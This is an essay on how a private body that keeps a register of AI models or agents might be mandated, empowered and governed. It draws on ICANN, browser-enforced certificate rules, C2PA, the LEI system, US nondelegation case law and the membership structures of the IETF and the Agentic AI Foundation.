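Domain names must be unique, so somebody has the final say over them and can act as an authority. Registration contracts can serve as its laws, and deleting a name works as a sanction because a computer without a listing becomes very hard to find. The jurisdiction is everyone who uses the DNS. To reach individuals, the central body could require each network to copy the central rules into its users' contracts, and delete the listing of any network that refused. Klein called this a "flow-down contract". None of these mechanisms depends on what the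 rules are about, so they could enforce rules on copyright, speech or anything else. Klein thought that "relatively minor changes" would be enough to make this possible.

ICANN has not become a general regulator of speech, as its refusal to remove Russian domain names suggests. The best evidence that the wording of its bylaws contributed comes from the planning of the 2026 round. ICANN's board wanted to be able to enforce voluntary promises by registries, which could include rules on what websites contain. According to *Jury still out on ICANN's content policing powers*, the board was convinced that it would have to amend the bylaws first, and key community groups declined to take a side. In June 2024 the board decided to exclude promises that restrict content from the new round. Because of the ban on regulating content, a decision that could have been made quietly in contracts became a public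 question about changing the bylaws, and the board couldn't get the support it needed.

But Klein's flow-down contract does exist in the standard agreement from the 2012 round. Registries must make registrars include a clause in every customer's contract that prohibits piracy, counterfeiting and fraud, among other things, and says that the domain name may be suspended for violations. ICANN has interpreted its own duty narrowly, checking that the clause is present but not ruling on particular websites. Still, the ban on piracy concerns content, and the exception for old contracts protects the clause from the argument that it exceeds ICANN's mission.

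Klein also overstated ICANN's reach, at least in the simplified version of his argument. ICANN's registration policies apply to generic endings such as .com, while the operators of country endings such as .de mostly set their own rules. Someone who dislikes ICANN's contract terms can register a name under a country ending instead.

BTW Media's *Mission limitation after the transition* argues that, in practice, a limit works only if somebody notices the breach, has standing to complain, can pay the lawyers, wins, and then gets ICANN to change its conduct. These requirements favour large companies.

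Klein was right that control of a chokepoint can serve almost any policy, but he overestimated how easily that would happen. The mandate's wording probably isn't the only obstacle. Registries also don't want the cost of policing content, and governments disagree about what to ban. An AI body might not have these other obstacles, especially if its members and the main governments all wanted it to do more.

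### ICANN's position on AI

In March 2026 ICANN declined an opportunity to claim a larger role. Matt Larson's post *Artificial Intelligence and the Work of ICANN* appeared on ICANN's blog on 24 March. According to Define Gravity's *Governance at Scale vs Truth at Scale* (2026), Larson thinks AI changes neither ICANN's core mission nor the basic design of the DNS. He expects more lookups by machines and more abuse, and sees a problem for policymaking when people can generate contributions in bulk.

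ICANN's bylaws let it treat an AI agent's domain name like any other. If the IETF wrote an agent protocol that needed a table of code values, ICANN could keep that table too, because its mission already includes protocol registries. Recording who is responsible for each agent or model would be a new task, and would need either a Fundamental Bylaws amendment or a different organisation.

### A draft mandate for a model registry

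Suppose a group of developers, cloud companies and researchers founds a separate non-profit to keep a register of AI models. Its mandate could borrow from ICANN's and fix some of the weaknesses.

> 1. **Purpose.** The Registry keeps a public list that gives each released version of an AI model one identifier and names the organisation responsible for it.
> 2. **Permitted tasks.** The Registry may only: (a) assign identifiers on request; (b) record a model's name, version, release date, responsible organisation and contact address; (c) confirm that the organisation exists and has authorised the entry; (d) correct or transfer entries, and mark them as withdrawn, disputed or subject to a court order; (e) publish the list free of charge; and (f) charge fees that cover the cost of these tasks.
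> 3. **Prohibited tasks.** The Registry may not: (a) test, rate or certify models; (b) refuse or remove an entry because of what a model can do, what it produces or who uses it; (c) require information that clause 2 does not list; (d) use contracts to make others do what this clause forbids; or (e) develop or sell AI models.
> 4. **New rules.** A new rule binds registered organisations only if it concerns a task in clause 2 and follows 60 days of public comment. The board may adopt an emergency rule without comment, but that rule ends after 180 days, and the board may replace it with a similar one only through the normal procedure.
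> 5. **Amendment.** Changing this mandate requires three quarters of all directors and three of the five member groups, with no more than one group objecting.
> 6. **Expiry.** This mandate ends on 31 December 2031 unless the majorities in clause 5 renew it after an independent review. A simple majority of directors may extend it once, for one year. If it ends, the Registry stops assigning identifiers and hands the list to a public archive.

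Clause 3(d) deals with Klein's flow-down contract, and clause 4 with the temporary policy that continued under another name. The expiry date means that those who want the body to continue must make the case for renewing it. It also lets any two member groups demand favours in return for renewal, so the directors can extend the date by a year to allow time for negotiation.

### Two requests that would strain it

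The first difficult request might be to delist unsafe models. For example, a company might release a model whose weights anyone can download, and a government laboratory might then find that it gives real help with making a dangerous virus. If several governments and cloud companies asked the Registry to remove the model, clause 3(b) would forbid the removal, and the directors would have to defend a refusal in the press.

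They would have a decent case, because removing the entry wouldn't delete any copies and would make the responsible organisation harder to find just when people needed to reach it. The laboratory could publish its own list of dangerous models, using the Registry's identifiers, and cloud companies could refuse to run anything on that list. This would achieve most of what the governments want and leave the judgement with people who can test a virus-related claim. Email providers already use separate lists of spam-sending domains in much the same way.

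The arrangement fails if nobody publishes the safety list. The directors could then prevent some harm by breaking their own rule, and many reasonable people would want them to. But once they had removed one model for safety reasons, they would find it harder to turn down a film studio that objected to a model's training data, or a government that objected to its political answers. A founder who finds this outcome unacceptable should set up the safety list at the same time as the Registry, under different management.

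Insurers and government buyers might also ask the Registry to add a column showing each model's safety test results. Many developers with good results would support this seemingly clerical change. But the Registry would have to decide which tests count, who may run them and what to do about a developer that reports only its best scores. Even if the column were voluntary, buyers would soon treat a blank as a bad sign, and the Registry would in effect be rating models.

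Clause 3(c) rules out a compulsory column for test results, but a voluntary one is harder to decide. Supporters would argue that it requires nothing from anybody. Opponents would reply that the closed list in clause 2 doesn't include test results, and theirs is the better reading. A modest compromise would be to amend the mandate so that an entry can link to whatever the developer publishes on its own website, with no scores in the register itself. The request for a column would probably attract far less public attention than the dangerous model, so the directors could much more easily approve it without noticing that they had changed the Registry's job.

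## Where a private body gets the power to enforce its rules

A mandate limits what a body may do, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to obey. ICANN can rely on its contracts, because a company that wants to run a domain ending has to sign one. A new AI body would have nothing comparable to offer, so it would have to get its power from elsewhere. That power could come from companies that control access to something people need, a law that requires people to use the body's list, or a government that delegates part of its authority. Whoever provides the power usually keeps considerable control over how the body uses it.

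### How browsers enforce the rules for web certificates

When someone opens a bank's website, the browser needs evidence that the computer at the other end really belongs to the bank's domain. A certificate provides it. This is a small signed file that links a domain name to a cryptographic key, and it works in four steps:

1. The website's owner proves to an issuer, known as a certificate authority, that they control the domain.
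2. The issuer signs a certificate, and the owner installs it on the website's server.
3. A visitor's browser checks the certificate against its own list of trusted issuers.
4. If the issuer isn't on the list, the browser shows a full-page warning instead of the website.

When the main browsers stop trusting a certificate issuer, they show warnings that drive visitors away from sites using its certificates. Few website owners will pay for such certificates, so the issuer has almost nothing left to sell them, even though no law has forbidden it to do business.

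The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary group of issuers and software companies that vote as two separate blocs, sets the shared rules for issuers. The Forum's *Ballot 193* (2017) states that a proposal then needed two-thirds of the issuers' votes and a majority of the software companies' votes, not counting abstentions. The ballot passed and cut the maximum lifetime of most web certificates from 39 months to 825 days.

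A certificate's lifetime matters because the certificate may remain usable until it expires, even if a thief copies the website's key or the domain changes hands. A shorter lifetime reduces this risk but means more renewals, which many organisations used to do by hand.

In 2019 the forum voted on a further cut in the maximum certificate lifetime, to a little over a year. According to the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC022v2* (2019), 11 issuers voted yes, 20 voted no and two abstained. The proposal failed because it needed two-thirds support and got 35%. A few months later Apple announced that its software would reject any new certificate lasting more than 398 days, starting in September 2020. Issuers complied because they could hardly sell certificates that failed on every iPhone, and the forum later added the same limit to its own requirements.

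### The vote for 47 days

Apple put its next proposal to a vote in the CA/Browser Forum. The forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) records that 25 issuers voted yes, none voted no and five abstained. All four browser makers that voted (Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla) were in favour. *Results of Review Period* (Zacharopoulos, 2025), a message to the forum's mailing list, reports that the change took effect on 16 May 2025, after a period in which members could have raised patent claims.

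According to *SC081v3 and the 47‑Day Certificate Era* (2025), the limit on a certificate's lifetime fell from 398 days to 200 on 15 March 2026, and will fall to 100 on 15 March 2027 and to 47 on 15 March 2029. By then, a check of who controls a domain will also be valid for only ten days. A website that now renews its certificate about twice a year will have to do so about eight times a year, which practically requires automation.

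TWCA of Taiwan, one of the abstaining issuers, thought the last step, from 100 days to 47, was too drastic, according to a voting statement quoted in AppViewX's *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days*. Some websites might fail to automate and give up encrypted connections, because browsers show a severe warning for an expired certificate but only a mild one for an unencrypted site. If TWCA is right, the rule would make part of the web less safe. The rule's supporters can reply that browser makers also control those warnings and could make the mild one harsher.

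Nobody voted no, although 20 issuers had rejected a much milder cut six years earlier. Some had probably learned that resistance was pointless. Others may have changed their minds on the merits, because automatic renewal had become more common and issuers can sell tools for it. *TLS Certificate Lifetimes Will Officially Reduce to 47 Days* (Davidson, 2025), written for the issuer DigiCert, describes a hotly contested ballot that went through several versions and took in comments from issuers and their customers. Google had earlier promoted a 90-day limit but voted for Apple's shorter one.

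### What happened to Entrust

Browsers can also act against a single issuer. In June 2024 Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, an established issuer. *Chrome's Entrust Certificate Distrust* quotes Google's reasons, which were a six-year pattern of compliance failures and broken promises to improve, with no measurable progress after Entrust's public incident reports.

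Entrust's chief executive, Wilkinson (2024), wrote in *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement* that the company was disappointed but understood what had led to the decision and was committed to improving. This did not change the outcome. DigiCert's *Google Chrome and Mozilla to Distrust New Issuance of Entrust Certificates*, a competitor's page inviting Entrust's customers to switch, gives the cut-off dates as 11 November 2024 for Chrome, 15 November for Apple and 30 November for Mozilla.

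Google designed the penalty to fall mostly on Entrust. Certificates issued before the cut-off date kept working until they expired. Cutting them all off at once would have punished thousands of websites for Entrust's mistakes. Website owners could gain time by buying one more Entrust certificate before the deadline, although Google (2024) warned that they would all eventually need another issuer. Administrators could simulate the change on their own machines beforehand.

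### Who governs, the forum or the browsers?

The forum formally makes the rules and each browser decides how to apply them, but in practice the browsers hold most of the power. Issuers can vote down a text, as they did in 2019, but they can't make Apple trust a certificate. A browser can impose its own limit or drop an issuer without the forum's approval. Entrust was still recorded as abstaining in the April 2025 vote on the 47-day limit, months after three of the four browser makers had stopped trusting its new certificates.

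The imbalance is even greater for the certificates that software companies use to sign their programs. The CA/Browser Forum's *Results of Ballot CSC-31* (2025) shows that seven issuers voted to shorten the lifetime of these certificates and two abstained. Microsoft cast the only vote on the software side. Under a rule like the 2017 one, which required at least one yes from each side, Microsoft could have blocked the ballot alone.

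The forum is still useful. Issuers get one text to follow instead of four, they know now what they will have to do in 2029, and their objections are on the public record. The browsers learn which rules issuers can actually carry out. Without the forum, they might learn this by breaking a lot of websites. So the forum is probably best understood as a place where the browsers negotiate with the issuers they regulate but can do without an agreement.

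Enforcement by browser makers has worked fairly well for certificates because a browser maker loses users if the web becomes unsafe, so its interests mostly match theirs. It may not work as well for AI. Cloud companies could enforce a model registry by refusing to host unlisted models, for example, but several of the largest also develop models, so they would sometimes have to decide whether to cut off a rival's models or their own. A plan that relies on gatekeepers should name them, explain why they would enforce a rule that costs them money, and set out what happens if one of them breaks the rules.

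### A trust list for the origin of media

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) is trying to build something similar for photographs, video and other media. Its standard lets a camera, an editing program or an AI image generator attach a signed record of where a file came from and what has happened to it. A program called a validator then checks the signature and can notify a viewer, for example, that an AI system generated the picture.

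The signature is useful only if the validator knows which signers to trust. C2PA (2025) compares its solution, a trust list, to the existing lists for web certificates and signed documents. C2PA introduced its official list in the January 2024 specification and moved it into a conformance programme in 2025. According to slides from LF Decentralized Trust (2025), the programme requires makers of signing and validating products to follow the specification, and certificate issuers to follow a separate certificate policy. It publishes one list of trusted issuers and another of conforming products. Applicants also sign legal agreements with C2PA, so it can rely on a contract as well as a list.

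Anyone may implement the standard without joining C2PA. But a company that wants an official signing certificate and a place on the product list has to go through the programme's evaluation and legal checks, according to C2PA's FAQ. This gives C2PA some power over companies that want the label.

C2PA has much less power over the programs that read the list. Until the end of 2025 it ran an interim list with an older and less secure trust model. The Content Authenticity Initiative reports that C2PA froze this list on 1 January 2026, but that validators can still use it and C2PA only encourages them to move to the new one. IPTC, a standards body for news organisations, also keeps its own list of verified publishers, which includes Agence France-Presse and RTÉ. The two lists can coexist because C2PA checks whether the signing product is sound, while IPTC checks whether the signer is a real news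 publisher.

The main difference from the web is that exclusion from the C2PA list has weaker consequences. A browser puts a warning in front of an entire website when it doesn't recognise the site's certificate, but a photograph without a recognised signature still appears on the screen. Many genuine photographs have no signature, so viewers have little reason to worry when one is missing. A camera maker removed from the list would be embarrassed but could go on selling cameras. The list would gain real force only if large platforms began hiding unsigned media or ranking it lower.

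That would bring risks. The World Privacy Forum points out that C2PA's own harms assessment includes loss of control over personal information and the enforced suppression of speech. Although C2PA doesn't set out to judge whether content is true, a platform that showed only signed media would make it hard for an anonymous witness to publish a video. A founder who wants stronger gatekeepers should therefore also consider whom they would shut out.

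### When the law requires a private code

A law can also give a private list force by requiring people to use it. The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) is a 20-character code that identifies a company or other organisation in financial trades. Regulators wanted it after the 2008 financial crisis, when Lehman Brothers collapsed and they struggled to work out which firms owed money to which others. The same firm could appear under different names and numbers in different databases.

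Three tiers of organisations run the system:

- The Regulatory Oversight Committee, made up of financial regulators and other public authorities from many countries, oversees the system in the public interest.
- The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), a private non-profit in Switzerland, accredits the issuers, checks the quality of their data and publishes the combined list free of charge.
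- Competing issuers sell the codes. A company picks an issuer and submits its details, and the issuer checks them against sources such as the national company register. The company is then supposed to renew each year, so that somebody checks the details again.

None of these organisations can punish a company for having no code. The financial rules do that. Since January 2018, an EU investment firm has had to obtain its client's LEI before carrying out a trade that it must report to regulators, if the client is the kind of organisation that can have one. People in the business summarise this as "no LEI, no trade." US rules on reporting swaps, a type of derivative contract, also use the code. The regulator decides who needs a code and can change its mind, while the issuer only confirms facts about the company. (An international registry of claims on aircraft gets its force from a treaty in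 a broadly similar way.)

This has produced a large register, with more than 3.1 million active codes and over 3.35 million in total at the end of June 2026, according to GLEIF's *Global LEI System Business Report* (2026). Issuers added about 92,000 codes that quarter, down from 100,000 the quarter before. They set their own prices, usually tens of dollars a year, and pass part of each fee to the foundation.

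But many companies get a code and then let it lapse. GLEIF's *The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) in Q2 2026* (2026) gives an overall renewal rate of 57.1%. LEI Worldwide, which sells the codes, calculated from GLEIF's April statistics that 38% of operating organisations' codes had lapsed. That would be roughly 1.2 million codes. A lapsed code is still unique and still points to the right company, but nobody has recently checked the company's address or owners.

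LEI Worldwide's breakdown by country suggests that companies keep their codes current when the law repeatedly requires them. Lapsed codes make up 60% of the total in the United States and 55% in the United Kingdom, but only 22% in Germany and 15% in India. A company that needs a code for one trade has no reason to pay again the next year. *LEI in figures* (2024) explains that in India, a company that owes banks 100 million rupees or more has needed a code since the end of April 2024 whenever it wants to renew or extend its credit.

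LEI Worldwide offers another explanation. It says the countries with the worst lapse rates have the most issuers, which compete to sell new codes instead of maintaining old ones. This fits less well with GLEIF's figures, which place the United States among the five least competitive markets. The difference in legal requirements looks like the better explanation, though both could contribute.

For a register of AI models or agents, the law should therefore require a current entry at recurring points, such as each annual insurance renewal or new government contract. If it requires an entry only once, the register will fill with outdated information.

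The drafting of the law also determines whether a private body's later changes have legal effect. If a regulation refers to a private document as it stood on a certain date, later changes have no legal effect until the regulator adopts them. This is impractical for a register that changes daily, so the law has to refer to whatever the register contains at the time. The keeper of the register can then change someone's legal position by editing an entry. This is harmless enough if the keeper only corrects addresses, but it becomes a kind of public power if the keeper can remove people. European courts have considered a related question about private standards that EU law relies on.

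### What US courts allow

A government can go further and give a private body powers that normally belong to the state, such as making binding rules or imposing fines. In the United States, the Constitution limits this. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) states that the federal government may not give a private party governmental authority without supervision. It may use private help if the helpers work under an agency with real authority over them.

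The doctrine goes back to *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that set miners' wages and hours on the basis of agreements between the largest coal producers and the mine workers. Smaller producers had to comply with terms that their competitors had negotiated. The Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form", because the people making the rules could have interests opposed to those of the people bound by them.

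Congress revised the law, and the new version reached the Court four years later in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins*. Boards of coal producers now proposed minimum prices to a federal commission, which could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld this arrangement, in which the industry still did much of the work but a public body made the decision.

In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court showed how light that supervision can be. Telecommunications companies must pay into a fund that makes phone and internet services more widely available. A private non-profit administers the fund and makes the projections used to calculate each company's payment. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) appoints the non-profit's board, approves its budget, can revise its projections and sets the final rate. The challengers complained that the FCC rubber-stamped the non-profit's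 figures. The Court replied that the agency's approval was enough, "regardless of how freely given," as long as nothing could take effect without it.

This keeps responsibility clear, even though a careless approval protects nobody. If the rate is too high, companies know the FCC set it and can sue the FCC or complain to Congress. The ruling also helps anyone designing a technical body, because the agency doesn't have to repeat the technical work.

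### The horseracing cases

The Court has not yet decided how much supervision a private body needs when it enforces rules instead of proposing them. The answer may come from horseracing, where Congress in 2020 authorised a private non-profit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, to write and enforce national rules on doping and racetrack safety. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a government agency, oversees the Authority.

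In the first challenge, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in November 2022 that the FTC had too little control over the authority's rules. Congress quickly gave the FTC the power to add to, change or cancel those rules, a change modeled on the law that governs private self-regulation of stockbrokers. All three appeals courts that have since considered the rulemaking powers have found them constitutional, according to *Off to the Races* (2026), an account by the law firm FBT Gibbons.

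Enforcement is much more contentious. The authority can investigate trainers, issue subpoenas, carry out searches, impose fines and go to court to stop violations. A trainer can contest a penalty in arbitration, then before an administrative law judge, and then ask the FTC to review it. But the penalty normally applies in the meantime, so a suspended trainer who eventually wins may already have lost a season's work.

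On 11 June 2026 the Fifth Circuit held that these enforcement powers were unconstitutional. The FTC could reverse a penalty afterwards, but it could not stop an investigation or a charge, and trainers might settle before any review. The court contrasted this with the private regulator of stockbrokers, whose supervising agency can enforce the rules itself, remove the regulator's directors and withdraw its registration. *Court of Appeals strikes a blow to HISA* (Hegarty, 2026) notes that the court had made the same objection in 2024. The Supreme Court told the Fifth Circuit to reconsider after *Consumers' Research*, and it reached the same conclusion.

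The Sixth Circuit had reached the opposite view in December 2025. It thought the prospect of review by a judge and the FTC was enough. It also noted that the FTC could use its power over the rules to supervise enforcement more closely, for example by requiring the authority to get permission before bringing a case. However, the challengers had to show that the law would be invalid in every application, which is very hard to do. The ruling therefore leaves room for a trainer to sue over how the authority treated them.

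The Fifth Circuit has the stronger point about supervision in practice. A power that the FTC could create for itself but hasn't created doesn't help a trainer under investigation today. The Sixth Circuit's argument is more persuasive as a reason to uphold the law, because the FTC could fix the problem without Congress.

On 15 May 2026, Oklahoma and other states asked the Supreme Court to review the Sixth Circuit's ruling, according to the Court's docket for *Oklahoma, et al., Petitioners v. United States, et al* (2026). The federal government has asked the Court to review the Fifth Circuit's ruling. Both petitions were pending on 8 September, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Fifth Circuit put its own ruling on hold, so the authority could keep operating in most of that court's territory, although litigation kept it out of Louisiana and West Virginia.

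There is also a dispute about who may run such a body. Under the Constitution's Appointments Clause, only the president or someone else the clause allows may appoint federal officers. Writing for the Fifth Circuit, Judge Duncan (2026) found no violation. Berry (2026) disagrees in *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause*, arguing that Congress gave the authority government power, so its directors need the same kind of appointment as federal officers. If the Supreme Court accepted this argument, a private body with delegated powers could no longer choose its own board, which would remove much of the reason for making it private.

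A government can also create this problem by controlling a body too closely. The Supreme Court held in 1995 that Amtrak, the passenger railway, was part of the government for free speech purposes, regardless of what the statute called it. Congress had created Amtrak to serve public goals, and the government kept permanent power to appoint most of its directors. An AI body created and controlled in the same way would have to respect the constitutional limits that apply to a public agency.

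### What a private body may decide alone

These cases suggest a working rule for the United States. **A private body may decide alone as long as its decisions bind only people who agreed to them or chose to rely on them. When the law compels others to comply, a public agency must be able to overrule the body before its decision takes effect.** This requirement is settled law for the body's rules, but for individual investigations and penalties it is a precaution, because the courts disagree about whether the Constitution requires it.

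Under this rule, Google could drop Entrust without any agency's permission. The government had given Google no power over certificates, so there was no delegation to supervise and the doctrine from the coal cases did not apply. Entrust's contracts and competition law might still have mattered.

| What the body does | People may ignore it or leave | The law compels people to comply |
|---|---|---|
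| Checks facts and keeps records | It decides alone | It does the work, and the agency can correct the result |
| Writes rules | It decides alone, within its contracts | The agency must be able to approve, change or reject each rule |
| Investigates and brings charges | It follows its contracts | Courts disagree, so the agency should be able to stop a case |
| Imposes a penalty or removes an entry | It follows its contracts | Courts disagree, so the agency should confirm the decision first |

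Because of *Carter Coal*, a board made up of large AI developers should not decide cases against their smaller competitors, even if an agency oversees it. The agency might approve whatever the board sent it, and the Court's objection to letting businesses regulate their rivals would still have some force.

Supervision also causes delay. The FTC approved the horseracing authority's $78.4 million budget for 2026 by a 2–0 vote in April, three and a half months into the budget year. Daily Racing Form's *FTC approves 2026 HISA budget* (2026) notes that the authority had submitted it the previous September and that there were government shutdowns in between. A racing season can go ahead with a late budget, but an AI registry would be useless if it had to wait seven months for permission to remove a fraudulent entry.

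### Striking an AI agent off a register

Suppose a non-profit keeps a register of AI agents that can buy things online. Each entry names the company responsible for the agent, and the non-profit may remove an entry if the company gave false details or no longer exists. A bank reports that an agent has placed thousands of fraudulent orders, and the non-profit finds that the company named in the agent's entry closed a year ago.

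If online shops and payment companies refuse unlisted agents by choice, the registry can remove this agent from its register the same day. Its contract with the agent's company should say so, and the shops should not use the register to shut out agents that compete with their own. But the shops and payment companies decide how much effect the removal has. A large payment company could block the agent an hour before the registry acted, or keep serving it afterwards. The registry could copy one feature of the Entrust case by having shops refuse new orders from the agent while they finish orders that honest customers had already paid for.

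Suppose a financial regulator tells banks to accept instructions only from agents with a valid entry. This resembles the LEI, because the registry checks a fact and the regulator's rule attaches a consequence to it. The regulator should still be able to tell banks to treat a particular agent as listed, in case the registry has made a mistake. This would take little effort, and the regulator could point to it if anyone claimed that it had handed its power to a private body. It would also help to let several organisations check companies' details, so that a single refusal isn't final.

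The arrangement becomes much harder to defend if the registry starts removing agents for "unsafe behaviour", because it would then be making a policy decision for every bank in the country. The regulator should decide which agents are safe enough to move money, or at least approve the registry's safety test.

Finally, suppose that Congress makes it illegal to operate any purchasing agent that isn't on the register. Striking off an entry is then a ban, and the registry looks a lot like the horseracing authority. A cautious procedure would be:

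1. The registry marks the entry as disputed, publishes the reason and notifies the company.
2. It sends the evidence and a proposed decision to the agency.
3. The agency confirms, changes or rejects the proposal within a few days, and the entry remains valid until then.
4. If the agency confirms it, the registry strikes off the entry, and the company can challenge the agency in court.

The weakness is that a fraudulent agent can do a lot of damage in a few days. The disputed mark helps because it lets gatekeepers such as shops and banks refuse the agent on their own judgement, though it bans nothing. Most of the quick protection would come from these gatekeepers, while the slower legal ban would go through the agency. This fails if the gatekeepers ignore the mark, or if they treat every mark as proof of guilt and ruin an honest company over a clerical error. If Congress also wants immediate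 bans, it should have the agency keep an official on duty to order them.

A founder could also make the agency's silence count as approval after the deadline. This would keep cases moving, but it is legally risky because *Consumers' Research* accepts approval that an agency gives freely, and an agency that never opened the file may not have given any. It would be safer to let the agency approve a batch of simple cases each day, such as those involving companies that no longer appear in the official company register, and spend its time on the disputed ones.

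Congress might prefer to keep a permanent power to appoint most of the registry's directors, to ensure public control. Under the Amtrak decision, the registry would then probably count as part of the government. It would have to respect the right to free speech, so it could not remove an agent from the register for its political answers. Many people would welcome that restriction, but the registry would no longer serve those who wanted a private body to keep the register out of the government's hands.

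## Who votes, who pays and how capture happens

The largest companies that use a register can come to control it even if no government does. Whether they do depends largely on who makes the decisions and who provides the money. Some technical bodies let anyone take part, some reserve seats for particular groups, and some sell memberships that include votes.

### Rough consensus at the IETF

The IETF has no formal members, so it can't hold a members' vote. Someone who wants to change an internet protocol argues for it on a working group's mailing list. The group's chairs decide when the group has reached "rough consensus". Everyone else in the IETF can then comment, and a committee of senior engineers approves the document or sends it back.

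Pete Resnick explained rough consensus in a 2014 memo, *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*. Chairs sometimes ask people in a meeting to hum for one option or another, but only to find disagreements, not to settle them. The group must address every technical objection, although it doesn't have to satisfy the person who raised it. In Resnick's view, five people in favour and a hundred against might still be rough consensus if the hundred only repeat an objection the group has already answered, so a company gains little by sending many people.

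The chairs have a lot of discretion under this system. The senior engineers appoint them, and a nominating committee chooses the senior engineers. The IETF draws that committee's ten voting members at random from volunteers with a record of taking part, and allows no more than two from the same employer.

Even so, a company that pays several engineers to follow a working group for three years will usually have more influence than a volunteer who reads the mailing list at night. The IETF can tolerate this imbalance partly because engineers can test many objections, and partly because nobody has to adopt a bad standard. A registry that must decide within a week whether a company has lied about its address has neither advantage.

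### Seats for groups at ICANN

ICANN sorts its participants by interest, with separate groups for registries, registrars, other businesses, trademark owners, internet providers, non-commercial users and technical experts, and an advisory committee for governments. A nominating committee picks eight of the sixteen voting directors, the community groups pick seven, and the chief executive holds the remaining seat. Policy on generic domain names goes through a council with two houses, and most decisions need support from both. One house represents registries and registrars, and the other represents other businesses and non-commercial groups.

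ICANN allocates seats by group, so a company can't gain one by sending a hundred extra people to a meeting. But someone has to decide which groups exist and how many seats each gets, and groups that already have seats will resist changes to that division.

In 2000 ICANN let internet users elect five directors online, and Karl Auerbach won the North American seat. ICANN dropped the elections two years later. In a comment under CircleID's *The Internet's Two Bodies*, Auerbach objects that ICANN puts people into camps and gives corporations a voice of their own. He argues that people have many interests and should weigh them for themselves. He says ICANN's approach has led to its capture by the companies it is supposed to regulate.

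The charge that registries and registrars have captured ICANN has some merit, since they hold one of the two houses that vote on domain policy and supply nearly all of ICANN's income. But "capture" is probably too strong a word for domain policy as a whole, because the other house can block them. They can more easily stop rules they dislike than impose rules on everyone else.

### Paid tiers at the Agentic AI Foundation

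The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets an AI application connect to outside tools and data. Anthropic gave it to the new Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025, when MCP's software kits had more than 97 million monthly downloads, according to Model Context Protocol's *MCP joins Agentic AI Foundation* (2025). Anthropic, Block and OpenAI co-founded the foundation as a fund within the Linux Foundation. It now hosts ten projects, including a protocol for communication between agents.

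Companies pay for their place in it. The Agentic AI Foundation lists these dues for organisations that already belong to the Linux Foundation:

| Tier | Dues | Formal power |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum (at most eight) | $350,000 | A guaranteed board seat each |
| Gold | $200,000 | A share in electing a Gold representative to the board |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, by number of employees | May nominate people for committees |
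| Associate (approved non-profits, universities and government bodies) | Free | No vote or board seat |

Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI hold all eight Platinum places in the Agentic AI Foundation, so no other company can buy a guaranteed seat. According to the foundation's membership announcement (2026), the US government's standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, joined as an Associate and so has no vote.

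Gold members get little formal power for their money. The foundation's announcements name 43 organisations that joined at that level. If all are still members and pay the listed price, they contribute $8.6 million, about three times the $2.8 million from the Platinum members. But the Agentic AI Foundation's *Governing Board* lists only one Gold representative, from Shopify.

The foundation's board sets the budget, decides on strategic investments, recruits members and approves new projects. Model Context Protocol says each project keeps "full autonomy" over its technical direction and daily work, so MCP's existing maintainers still decide what goes into the protocol. Other Linux Foundation funds divide the work similarly. Under the charter of LF Edge (2021), which supports software for computing close to the user, a board manages the fund and every technical project has its own charter.

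A Technical Committee, which sits between the board and the projects, sets the requirements for new projects and reviews proposals in meetings that anyone may watch. The board appointed one person from each Platinum member to the committee (Nalley, 2026, *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*). Under the Agentic AI Foundation's instructions for applicants, a new project needs votes from more than half the committee (five of the eight) and then the board's final approval. The project's contributor doesn't have to be a member and doesn't gain a seat if the project is accepted.

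In 2026 the board and the committee added an easier entry stage. Surtani (2026) writes that the old rules required wide production use and a diverse set of maintainers, which the newest projects couldn't yet show. The change was sensible and helps small developers, but the same eight companies hold nearly every seat in the two groups that made it.

A company can't pay $350,000 to have a clause added to MCP. But money and technical decisions are less separate in practice than under the formal rules, because some people have roles on both sides. OpenAI's Nick Cooper, for example, sits on the board and is also a core maintainer of MCP.

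This is tolerable for open-source software, since developers who dislike the foundation's choices can copy the code and continue without it. A register of unique identifiers would be much harder to leave. If the eight largest AI companies had the same guaranteed seats there, their competitors would have good reason to worry about being treated unfairly.

### How far people trust ICANN

ICANN has worked harder than most private bodies to persuade people that its decisions are fair. Political scientists Hortense Jongen and Jan Aart Scholte studied whether it has succeeded, and why, in *Institutional sources of legitimacy in multistakeholder global governance at ICANN* (2023). They interviewed 467 participants, using both fixed and open-ended questions.

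The interviews for *Legitimacy in Multistakeholder Global Governance at ICANN* (Jongen and Scholte, 2021) ran from October 2018 to July 2019. The sample included all 30 people who had served on ICANN's board between 2015 and 2018, 132 staff members and 305 people from the community groups. 41% of the community members approached agreed to an interview, compared with 72.5% of staff.

Jongen and Scholte asked participants about ICANN's purpose, procedures and performance. They divided procedures and performance into democratic, fair and technocratic qualities, with "technocratic" meaning roughly whether ICANN uses expertise well and gets the technical job done. In a conference version of the study, participants were most satisfied with ICANN's purpose, technical results and democratic procedures. They were less satisfied with the fairness of its procedures and with how democratic and fair its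 outcomes were.

All three areas were connected with confidence in ICANN, but not equally:

- **Purpose:** People who were happier with several aspects of ICANN's purpose tended to have more confidence in it.
- **Procedure:** Satisfaction with democratic, fair and technocratic procedures went with higher confidence.
- **Performance:** Only technical results had a clear connection. The conference version lists no such link for democratic or fair outcomes.

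The journal version adds that people's confidence in the institution also depends on their own circumstances and the societies they live in, so the institution's qualities explain only part of it. *Inequality and legitimacy in global governance* (Jongen and Scholte, 2022) found no relationship between how unequal participants thought ICANN was and how legitimate they considered it, so a founder can't count on satisfied insiders to speak up for people who are worse off.

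These are correlations, and the influence could run the other way. Someone who already trusts ICANN may judge its procedures generously.

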